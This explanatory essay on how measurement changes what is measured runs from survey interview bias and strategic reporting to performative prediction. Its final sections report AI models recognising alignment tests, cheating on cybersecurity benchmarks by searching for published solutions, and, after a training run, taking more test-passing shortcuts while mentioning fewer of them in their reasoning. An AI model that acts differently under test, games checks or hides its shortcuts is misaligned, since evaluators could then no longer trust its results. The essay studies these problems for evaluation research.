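The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines all eight groups rather than treating one interview as correct, and it keeps the schedule the same from month to month. In 1975 Barbara Bailar pointed out that a bias of a constant number of points cancels when one month is subtracted from another. For example, if the survey is always half a point too low, a rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 4.5% to 9.5%, which is still 5 points. But Gary Solon found in 1986 that the bias was not a constant number of points. If the survey instead picks up 90% of unemployment, the same rise appears as 4.5% to 9%, which understates the increase by half a point.

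The Bureau also uses a *composite estimator*. Three-quarters of the sample is normally the same from one month to the next (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*). The estimator uses the previous month's data and the change within the groups that are in both months, which reduces random error. It cannot show which interview gives the right level of unemployment. Ahn and Hamilton also note that when the same people are followed, more seem to leave unemployment than enter it, because reported unemployment falls with each interview.

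### A bias that changed

The bias has grown over time. Krueger and colleagues found that the gap between the first and last interviews averaged 0.5 percentage points in 1976–1980 (7.3% against 6.8%) and 1 point in 2009–2013 (9.3% against 8.3%). Each additional interview lowered the measured rate by about 0.9% of its value before 1994 and by about 1.9% afterwards. An analyst who kept using an estimate from the 1980s would have removed only about half of the bias after 1994.

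In 1994 the survey switched to computer-assisted interviews and changed the wording of several questions. The share of eligible households that did not respond also jumped by about 2 percentage points. When Krueger and colleagues adjusted for non-response, the jump in the bias shrank by almost half. The bias also grew less among people who answered all eight interviews than among those who missed some. These results suggest that non-response contributed to the change, but that the redesign also changed how people answered. Krueger and colleagues note that they have no experiment to prove this.

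They found no such bias in Canada's labour force survey and a much smaller one in Britain's. So repeated interviews don't always produce the American pattern, and a correction from one country could make another country's figures less accurate.

Krueger and colleagues also doubted that repeated questions about job search were the main cause, because much of the bias appeared among people who had been unemployed for only a few weeks and had had little time to grow tired of reporting it. Ahn and Hamilton found a flaw in this argument. Since 1994, when someone is unemployed two months in a row, the survey has added four or five weeks to their earlier answer instead of asking again how long they have been looking for work. Nobody who was unemployed at the first interview can therefore appear as newly unemployed at the second. In their data, the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks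 fell from 39,000 at the first interview to 30,000 at the second, while the number unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks rose from 28,000 to 34,000. Much of the apparent drop in short-term unemployment thus results from how the survey records time.

A better comparison follows the same people over time. Ahn and Hamilton found that unemployment fell from 6.50% at the first interview to 6.23% at the second among people who answered both, so unemployed people dropping out of the survey can't explain the fall.

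### Modelling each interview as a different instrument

Ahn and Hamilton treat each interview number as a different "interview technology" and estimate how, for example, households at their fifth interview would have answered if it had been their first. They compare the groups' answers over several years and use the average differences to convert later answers into first-interview answers. They also treat people missing from the survey as a separate category, because some people whom interviewers miss one month turn up in another. Adjusting for interview number adds 0.6 percentage points to the average unemployment rate, and adjusting for missing people adds another 0.3. Their final estimate is 2 points above the official rate, partly because they also count as unemployed some people whom the survey classifies as outside the labour force.

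The same method could instead translate every answer into eighth-interview answers, which would lower the rate. Choosing the first interview as the standard requires a theory of why answers change. Ahn and Hamilton think people feel ashamed of being unemployed and lose interest in the survey. Part of their evidence is that people who answer for themselves account for half the responses but two-thirds of the bias. Also, the extra people counted as outside the labour force at later interviews are mostly described as retired or disabled, and an answer of "retired" can shorten the interview for someone over 50.

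Respondents may instead misunderstand the questions at first and learn what they mean, in which case the later answers would be better and the adjustment would go in the wrong direction. Ahn and Hamilton reply that the bias grew among college graduates after the 2008 recession and later shrank, and graduates are unlikely to have become temporarily more confused. This is good evidence against confusion as the main cause, but not direct evidence of shame. We also can't tell from the answers alone whether people stopped reporting their job search or really searched less.

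Krueger and colleagues tried to judge the interviews by how well they tracked other economic statistics. The earlier interviews tracked factory capacity use and insured unemployment slightly better, but a rate that gave them more weight predicted inflation and growth no better than the official rate. This doesn't settle which interviews give the right level of unemployment, since a rate that is always a tenth too low would track the economy just as well.

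### The missing month

The federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 accidentally separated the number of interviews a household had given from the time since it entered the sample, which normally increase together. Nobody conducted the October survey, but the schedule moved on, so in November the households listed as being in their second month were having their first interview. If their answers resembled ordinary first-interview answers, that would be evidence that the number of interviews matters, not the time in the sample.

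Ahn and Hamilton had already studied people whom interviewers first reached in the second month, and found a high unemployment rate of 7.4%. But those people had missed the first interview for their own reasons, and people who miss interviews are more often unemployed. In October 2025, the government caused the missed interviews.

The comparison is clearest for response rates. *A Missing Piece* (Rodgers) found that the delayed households responded at low rates, much like households at their first interview in other months. The comparison is less useful for unemployment because one group contains about 7,500 addresses, and by a rough calculation chance alone could easily move its unemployment rate by 0.3 points, about as much as the expected difference between a first and a second interview. Conditions were also unusual in November, when new households did not get the usual letter before the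 interview and the overall response rate fell to a record low of 64.0% (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*).

Miller and Pitts found that households that joined after the shutdown continued to respond less than earlier trends would predict in 12 of the 13 response rates they could examine up to February 2026. The overall rate had returned to its trend by then, but only because households that joined before the shutdown were responding unusually well. The last of those households will leave the survey by January 2027. If the newer households also differ in how their answers change, past differences between interviews will be a worse guide. Ahn and Hamilton's method would adapt slowly because it gives data from three years earlier about half as much weight as current data.

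According to Legis1, the Bureau expects to publish a new study of non-response bias by the end of 2026. Researchers and officials have also suggested using unemployment insurance records. These would help check some answers, but they can't supply the true unemployment rate because many people look for work without receiving benefits.

### Is a theory necessary?

Randomised comparisons are a serious challenge to the demand for theories of instruments. The flu trial estimated the average effect of posting a questionnaire without showing whether it worked by reminding patients, making them feel committed or worrying them. An organisation that surveys its members every year could leave out a random tenth of them each time and check everyone's behaviour in its records. It would then notice if the effect changed, even without learning why. Researchers who can do this don't need a theory to justify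 correcting for the average effect.

The estimate is still an average over the people in the trial. Suppose a questionnaire raises clinic attendance by 6 percentage points among forgetful patients and has no effect on others. If half the patients in the trial are forgetful, the average effect is 3 points. In a town where only a tenth are forgetful, it is 0.6 points, and subtracting 3 points from the survey result would produce a larger error than making no correction. Researchers could adjust for this difference only if they had suspected that forgetfulness mattered and recorded it.

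Generalizing to a new question is riskier, since a questionnaire about drinking may affect people by embarrassing them instead of reminding them. Another experiment will usually be a more reliable guide to the new question's effect than the existing theories.

Experiments help less when no unobtrusive record exists, as with pain, loneliness or most job searches, because an unmeasured group then provides no data to compare. Researchers can make the measurement less intrusive, or ask each person only once so that earlier interviews can't affect the answers. They can also randomly vary how often they ask, but this only compares different amounts of measurement, since every group is measured at least once.

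Suppose a survey interviews three randomly chosen groups in the same month, one for the first time, one for the second and one for the third, and 62%, 64% and 65% report looking for work. If each interview adds half as much as the one before, the first added 4 points, and the figure without any interview would be 58%. If the first interview added the same 2 points as the second, the figure would be 60%. If people change their answers only once they know what to expect, the first interview added nothing, and 62% is correct. The electrician could calculate the undisturbed voltage from two readings because the circuit law specifies how the disturbance grows. Without a comparable theory of interviews, the researcher should report at least the range from 58% to 62%.

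## When people care how the measurement will be used

A building manager choosing one temperature for a whole office might ask the occupants what they prefer and set the heating to the average. Occupants who know this have a reason to exaggerate. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, use this example to study how to estimate an average from people who want to influence the result. Michelson adopts it as a model for dealing with reflexive measurement.

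Suppose five occupants prefer 18, 20, 21, 23 and 30 degrees. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 22.4. But if the other four answer honestly, the occupant who prefers 30 can raise the mean to exactly 30 by reporting 68, because (18 + 20 + 21 + 23 + 68) / 5 = 30.

The manager could accept only answers between 10 and 35, but then everyone has a reason to lie. Occupants who find the result too cold report 35, and those who find it too warm report 10. The answers settle at 10, 10, 15, 35 and 35, with a mean of 21. This is an equilibrium because nobody can get a better temperature by changing only their own answer. The occupant who prefers 21 keeps the temperature there by reporting 15.

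Nobody's preference has changed, so Y(1) equals Y(0) and the only problem is e, the distortion of the report. The answers are wrong by 8.2 degrees on average, but the errors run in both directions and partly cancel, so the mean is only 1.4 degrees too low. A manager who saw only the mean could not tell that all five people had lied.

### Why the median removes the reason to lie

If the manager instead promises to use the median, the middle answer, honest answers give 21 degrees and nobody can gain by lying. For the occupant who prefers 30, the other answers are 18, 20, 21 and 23, so the median will be between 20 and 21 whatever they report. The best result they can get is 21, which an honest answer already produces. The same reasoning applies to everyone, because the other people's answers limit the median to a range, and an honest report gives the point in that range closest to what the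 person wants.

*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) uses this fact to extend the argument to two dimensions. For example, planners choosing a site for a clinic could take the median of residents' preferred east–west positions and, separately, the median of their preferred north–south positions. Residents do best by reporting their preferences honestly, even if the planners first rotate the two axes by a random angle.

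The argument assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who would enjoy 26 degrees in a T-shirt or 18 in a jumper, but dislikes everything in between, violates this assumption. If this person replaces the occupant who prefers 30 and honestly reports 26, the median is 21. Reporting 18 would lower it to 20, which this person might like better.

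People also have to know the rule and believe that the manager will follow it. In the 2022 essay, Michelson accepts that this is a strong assumption, so problems of exactly this kind won't come up every day. It also matters how the rule defines the median for an even number of people. Statisticians usually average the two middle answers, but Caragiannis and colleagues point out that this version can reward misreporting. If four people prefer 18, 20, 24 and 30, the usual median is 22, and the person who prefers 24 can get it by reporting 28. Always using the lower middle answer, or always the upper, solves the problem.

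The median encourages honest answers, but it estimates the mean less accurately than an average of honest answers would. When preferences follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 157 answers to be as precise as the average of 100 honest ones. When preferences are lopsided, the median may be far from the mean however many people answer. If just over half the occupants want 10 degrees and the rest want 35, the mean is about 22 and the median is 10.

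Other truthful rules can do better. In 1980 Hervé Moulin characterised all the rules that are truthful, treat everyone alike and never give a result outside the range of the answers. Each rule adds fixed numbers, called *phantoms*, to the answers and takes the median of the whole set, with one fewer phantom than there are people. With five occupants, the manager could put phantoms at 15, 20, 25 and 30. If two occupants want 10 degrees and three want 35, the ordinary median is 35, but the median with phantoms is 25, the same as the mean.

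Caragiannis and colleagues show how much this can help in the worst case. With values between 0 and 1 and a very large sample, the mean squared error can reach 1/4 for the ordinary median but only 1/16 for the best truthful rule. This means the estimate can be off by half the range with the median and by a quarter of it with the best truthful rule.

In the office, the evenly spaced phantoms produce the same temperature as the mean does when occupants compete by exaggerating. If *k* occupants report 35 and the rest report 10, the mean is 10 + 5*k*, and the phantoms are at exactly these values. With the original five preferences, both methods give 21. The truthful rule therefore gets honest answers without changing the temperature. Once the manager has set the heating this way, a researcher could average those answers to find the true mean of 22.4, provided the occupants don't care what happens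 to that figure.

### One formula with two justifications

Statisticians already had reason to use the median because it is robust to outliers. Michelson contrasts robust methods such as Huber's with the temperature example, but both arguments can lead to the same formula, so it is unclear whether the theory about people's motives adds anything.

People can still gain by lying under some robust formulas. One is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. If the five occupants answer honestly, the result is (20 + 21 + 23) ÷ 3, or 21.3 degrees. But the occupant who prefers 23 can report 28, which raises the result to exactly 23. A statistician worried only about typing errors might reasonably choose the trimmed mean, but one who expected people to adjust their answers to suit the formula would have a reason to avoid it.

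### Making honesty worthwhile

In the 2023 essay, Michelson calls a measurement *reflexively optimal* if it leads people to respond in a way that accurately represents the population. People should benefit from telling the truth, or at least have nothing to gain by lying or withholding information.

The idea owes much to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1995 that researchers should be able to test a psychological theory even on people who know it, though such people can sometimes confirm or refute it at will. Kenneth Gergen had discussed using only uninformed participants instead. Luce recommended designing studies so that it "behooves the subjects to reveal their true preferences".

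In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method, now well known in economics, that gives people a reason to say truthfully what something is worth to them. A participant states the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the mug at that price. Suppose the mug is worth £8 to her. If she says £12, she may have to pay £10, and if she says £5, she may miss the chance to buy it for £6, so her best choice is to say £8.

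Michelson proposes reflexive optimality only for measurements that affect the data without changing the phenomenon, which is a narrower scope than the name suggests. Good incentives can reduce e, but they can't undo the effect of a questionnaire that has already led someone to get vaccinated.

Researchers often have little control over the consequences of an answer. An undocumented immigrant has good reason to lie to ICE, whatever statistic the agency plans to calculate. To make honesty safer, a survey would have to limit what each answer reveals about the person who gives it.

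### Hiding the answer in random noise

Stanley Warner suggested a way to do this in 1965, called *randomised response*. Suppose a survey is about tax evasion. Each respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "I have evaded tax", and otherwise on "I have not evaded tax". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. If π is the share of people who have evaded tax and everyone follows the instructions, then

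share saying yes = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (share saying yes − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1).

The probability p can be anything except one half, because then the answers would contain no information. If p is 70% and 38% of people say yes, the estimate is (38% − 30%) ÷ 40%, or 20%. The interviewer learns the share of evaders without learning who they are. Only about 37% of the people who say yes have evaded tax.

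This protection makes the estimate much noisier. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The survey would need about 9,200 people to match the direct question's precision.

Randomised response also leaves some incentive to lie. A yes raises the probability that the person has evaded tax from 20% to 37%, while a no lowers it to 10%, so somebody who cares only about avoiding suspicion should still say no. But the method reduces the suspicion that a truthful yes brings, which may be enough for people who would rather tell the truth.

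When people ignore the instructions, the formula magnifies the resulting error. If half the evaders always say no, the share saying yes falls to 31% and the estimate to 2.5%. If half the evaders had lied in answer to a direct question, the estimate would have been 10%. If a quarter of all respondents say no regardless of the pointer, only 28.5% say yes, and the estimate is negative, at about −4%.

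Tests of randomised response against known facts have had mixed results. In the Chicago experiment by Locander, Sudman and Bradburn on people charged with drunken driving, an estimated 35% of the randomised-response group concealed the charge, compared with about half under the other methods, though the groups were small. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined six studies that could check individual answers. With randomised response, an average of 38% of answers were still wrong, through lying or confusion, compared with 49% with other methods.

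In 2016 Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared survey estimates with the official results of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. A direct question considerably underestimated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came much closer. Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann got less encouraging results in 2018, when they asked 6,505 people online about cheating in dice games and compared the answers with the respondents' actual behaviour. Two standard versions of randomised response did no better than a direct question. A third version, the crosswise model, reduced false denials but increased false confessions.

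The Mississippi study could not have detected such a problem, because it compared only totals, in which false confessions can cancel false denials. Experiments that Leslie John and colleagues published in 2018 suggest another reason for the failures. Some innocent people worry that an interviewer will take a yes as a confession, so they say no when the instructions call for a yes. In some of these experiments the estimates were negative.

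### High-stakes tests in Chicago

Survey respondents can usually change only what they report. When an institution rewards people for a score, they may also change the thing being measured, for better or worse.

Two laws describe how using a measure to make decisions can undermine it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, although Michelson attributes it to Goodhart. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

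Chicago's public schools are a well-documented example. In 1996 the district attached serious consequences to a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, and scores rose sharply. The district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades needed a minimum score to move up a grade.

Some of the rise was fraud. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had the same unlikely run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. In 2002 the district let them test the method by retesting about 120 classrooms under close supervision. Scores dropped by more than a full grade level on average in the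 suspected classrooms, but hardly changed in classrooms that had large gains without suspicious answers.

Cheating on this scale can't explain the increase across the district. If 5% of classrooms each gained a full grade level by fraud, the district average would rise by only a twentieth of a grade level, or about two weeks of schooling.

In a 2005 paper, Jacob examined the rest of the increase. Scores had risen compared with Chicago's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities, but younger pupils did no better than before on a state exam that had no consequences for them. His analysis of individual questions suggested the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater effort. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

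These responses affect the data and the phenomenon differently. When a teacher fills in the right answers, the pupils learn nothing, so the whole effect is in e. When a teacher drills pupils on the kinds of fractions in the test, they do learn something, but their scores rise by more than their general ability in mathematics. (Developers who train an AI model for a particular benchmark can produce a similar gap.) Spending less time on science may leave pupils knowing less about a subject the test doesn't cover. This is Campbell's distortion of the process itself, and even a perfectly accurate mathematics score would not reveal it.

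The state exam could have missed some real learning, because pupils may not have tried as hard on a test that didn't matter to them. But that learning would have to show up only on the other test, so a large general improvement among younger pupils is unlikely.

### Gaming, improvement and causation

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formally define the distinction between gaming and improvement in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. In the paper's main example, a software company screens job applicants partly on how much they have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants find out and contribute more.

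This makes them better engineers if contributing teaches people to program. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's rating but not their skill. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

The definition of improvement is

average skill after people respond to the rule − average skill without the rule.

In the notation used for surveys, this is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), with the decision rule in place of the questionnaire. Miller, Milli and Hardt say that the rule encourages improvement if this average is positive and gaming otherwise. The average can be positive even when most applicants don't improve. If 20 applicants in 100 gain ten points of skill while the other 80 only pad their records, the average rises by two points and the rule counts as encouraging improvement.

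They then prove that designing rules that encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a method could take ordinary data on any group of applicants, along with how hard each feature is to change, and always find a rule that improves them or correctly report that none exists. If applicants can change only their open-source contributions, the method will find a rule if contributing improves skill and report failure if it doesn't, which reveals whether contributions cause skill. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables would reveal the direction of every link, which ordinary data generally cannot do.

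The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. Miller, Milli and Hardt stress that their theorem doesn't rule out good incentives. It means that anyone who designs them must have solved a causal problem, perhaps without noticing.

Institutions need not reward only causes of what they want. The same paper shows that a rule based on a mere effect can work if the easiest way to change the effect is to change its cause as well. For example, a high score on a school test doesn't cause knowledge of mathematics, but the test encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get a high score, and fraud if changing the answer sheets is easier. Chicago could therefore make its test reward learning more by supervising it better, even with the same questions.

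*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) reports that classifiers based on causes achieve the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large adaptation, provided the noise is bounded in a certain way. For instance, a bank that lends on the basis of income can still make good decisions after applicants raise their incomes, because a higher income helps them repay. A bank that relies on how carefully applicants fill in the form can become less accurate once they start taking more care, because that care doesn't help them repay.

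A decision-maker can also get the causal knowledge by experimenting. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, the decision-maker tries a series of rules and observes how people respond, which gets around the difficulty that Miller, Milli and Hardt identified. The company could reward contributions in one season and not in the next, and test the applicants' skills in both. That would show whether the rule improves applicants even if nobody knew why, just as a randomised trial can show whether a questionnaire changes the people who answer it.

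### Predictions that change the outcome

Strategic classification is a special case of a broader problem called *performative prediction*, in which using a predictive model changes the data the model is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself.

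In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0% and 100%. If small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

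Without that smoothness there may be no correct forecast. Suppose everyone goes to the beach when it is forecast to be less than half full, and nobody goes otherwise. Then every public forecast from 0% to 100% is wrong.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. The model's *risk* is its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. There are then two ways for a model to be good:

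- It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower risk on the data that this model produces.
- It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower risk on the data that the other model would itself produce.

A video site makes the difference concrete. Its model predicts the probability θ that a visitor will watch a certain video, and the site displays the video more prominently when θ is higher. Suppose the share of visitors who watch is

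s = 0.2 + 0.6θ.

The loss for each visitor is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the visitor watches and 0 if not. The average loss is then (θ − s)² + s(1 − s). The first term comes from predicting the wrong share, and the second from not knowing which visitors will watch.

| Prediction θ | Share who watch | Loss from predicting the wrong share | Loss from not knowing who will watch | Average loss |
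|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The prediction of 0.5 is stable because half the visitors watch, so the data give no reason to change it. But it has the highest average loss of any prediction between 0 and 1. Although predicting 0 or 1 estimates the share less accurately, it makes visitors behave more alike, so they are easier to predict.

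Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to reach a low loss *learning* and *steering*. If the site switched from 0.5 to 1 and visitors didn't react, the average loss would rise to 0.5. The loss actually falls to 0.2, only because the new prediction changes what people watch.

The two extreme predictions have the same loss, though a site that sells advertising would surely prefer the one that brings 80% of visitors to the video. As *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes, a loss function in this setting can favor certain outcomes as well as accurate predictions.

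### What retraining can and cannot find

Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining their models. The video site could start with a prediction of 0, see that 20% of visitors watch, and change the prediction to 0.2. Then 32% watch, and after the next update 39%, and the prediction gradually approaches 0.5. The site only has to keep collecting data while its predictions are in use, and can do this without a model of how visitors respond.

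Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. For retraining to converge in the video example, the outcome must change by less than one point for each one-point change in the prediction, and it changes by 0.6.

A stronger reaction can make retraining fail. Suppose a traffic service publishes how many cars a minute it expects on a bypass, and drivers avoid the road when the number is high, so that

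actual cars = 110 − 1.2 × predicted cars.

A prediction of 50 would come true. But if the service first predicts 45, it counts 56 cars. If it then predicts 56, it counts about 43, and if it next predicts 43, it counts nearly 59, so the error grows with each correction.

The first two predictions are enough to find the correct one if the service assumes that traffic changes linearly with the prediction. Raising the prediction by 11 reduced the traffic by 13.2, which gives a slope of −1.2 and a correct prediction of 50. The service needs a model of how traffic responds to the prediction, but it still doesn't need to know why drivers react.

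To find optimal models, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, similarly recommend first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model with that response in mind. They prove that a stable model can have the highest possible risk even when the loss is well behaved, as in the video example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise shows that predictions can be well calibrated to the outcomes they cause while maximising the risk. Retraining won't reveal this, because it only checks a model against data that the current model helped create.

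Finding the optimal model therefore requires more assumptions, which might be wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* reports that every method available in 2022 relied on strong assumptions about how outcomes respond. Even the usual theory of retraining assumes a smooth response. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this assumption replaces a model of what people want. It is least plausible where a small difference has large consequences. In Chicago, for example, one more correct answer could lift a child to the minimum score and decide whether the child repeated a year.

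Reflexive optimality is closer to performative stability than to performative optimality, since reflexive optimality and stability both require data or predictions that match the facts. Michelson relates it to performative optimality, with the difference that it involves no predictive model or retraining. This comparison is misleading because retraining leads to stable models, which are not necessarily optimal, and an optimal prediction may be deliberately inaccurate. A prediction that everyone will watch the video, when only 80% do, is poor evidence about visitors.

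But a stable prediction matches Y(1), what people do while the model is in use. That is the right target for a site deciding how much server capacity it needs. A researcher can't use it to learn how many visitors would have chosen the video if the site had made no predictions. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include the case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. A prediction of 0 can't stand in for that case, because it leads the site to bury the video. If the site listed its videos alphabetically, perhaps 35% of visitors would watch, and retraining the model would not produce that number.

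*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to searching for equilibrium at all. It argues that applied machine learning always changes the world it predicts, so institutions should keep examining what their models do. The paper is right that a stable model can be a bad one, and that somebody has to decide which outcomes are worth having. But institutions can judge a model better if they know what would have happened without it. The video site could find out by showing a randomly chosen group of visitors an alphabetical list and counting how many watch.

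## Testing AI models that can recognise a test

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models to predict how the models will behave in ordinary use, but some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use. In the notation used for surveys, Y(1) is what a model does in a test and Y(0) is what it would do on the same task in ordinary use.

A test starts with a prompt that sets a task. The model may also get tools, such as a web browser. If it does, it takes a step, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of turns. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers run the same test many times. They then grade the transcripts, often with the help of another AI model.

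The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, distinguishes two kinds of test in *Investigating models for misalignment*. A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test checks whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Recognising a test won't help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it, but it could easily affect whether the model breaks a rule.

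Alignment tests often use simulated tools to avoid real damage. With Petri, an open-source testing program, one AI model makes up the results of another's actions, so a command to delete a file deletes nothing. However, the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Models have a major advantage over people as research subjects. Testing a model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Researchers can therefore test any number of identical copies, and no copy is affected by the tests run on the others. This means Michelson's objection that nobody can be primed twice doesn't apply.

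### How researchers measure test recognition

One method is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure called AUC. Given one random transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, it would therefore rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

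*EvalDetectBench* (2026) builds on that study with 746 transcripts, and it collects the test transcripts afresh from each model it examines. Of the 413 test transcripts, 315 are chats and the rest show models carrying out tasks with tools. Of the 333 transcripts from ordinary use, only 188 are chats. A model that called every chat a test and everything else ordinary use would be right 62% of the time, with an AUC of 0.60, by recognising only the format. It is therefore important to look at the two formats separately.

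Sorting transcripts on request is also different from noticing a test in the middle of a task. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. They can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with linear probes, which classify a prompt from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. In all six models, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also be detecting a difference in topic or style.

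These methods can give very different results for the same model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. But when researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test, at least in part, in 45% of its answers. The model may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. Or the question may have made it look for a purpose it hadn't considered, much as an interviewer's question can lead someone to form an opinion, in which case the measurement of test recognition would itself be reflexive.

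Researchers usually call this ability "evaluation awareness", but none of these methods shows that a model experiences anything. A spam filter can tell advertisements from letters without being conscious of either. Whether recognising a test meets Michelson's awareness condition depends on what awareness is, but the causal definition only requires that testing can change what the model does.

Developers publish some figures on test recognition in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document describing an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results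 would not be reliable. Rates from different cards are hard to compare because they depend on the tasks and on what the grader counts as a mention.

Models also mistake real work for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning that made this mistake at a rate of 0.76% in its internal use of its models.

### When the questions enter the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published benchmark's questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. Publishing a benchmark can therefore change later models, whether or not they recognise it as a test, even though taking the test doesn't change a model.

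Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of the questions in a benchmark. Its score will be

30% + 70% × 60% = 72%.

The score correctly records how many of these questions the model can answer, but overstates how well it would do on new ones. The model would score 72% again on the same benchmark, but 60% on new questions of equal difficulty.

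In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues applied this remedy to a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, writing about 1,200 new problems in the same style. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. The comparison depends on the new problems being exactly as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

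A model with internet access can also look up a published answer during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching for a published solution. That leaves a legitimate pass rate of 26.1%. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Auditors can find a web search in the transcript, but a memorised answer may look just like one the model worked out.

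### When training changes what the reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning often shows when it is taking a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the checks without doing the job. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for reasoning about shortcuts, because a penalty meant for taking them also applied to its written reasoning.

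Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. By the end, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts were 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

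Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end. Someone reading the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might conclude that the model had improved. Correcting for the 11.2% that went unmentioned at the start would raise the final count only from 80 to 90, still far below 126. The correction fails because the size of the error changed between the first measurement and the last, which is the kind of failure Michelson warns about.

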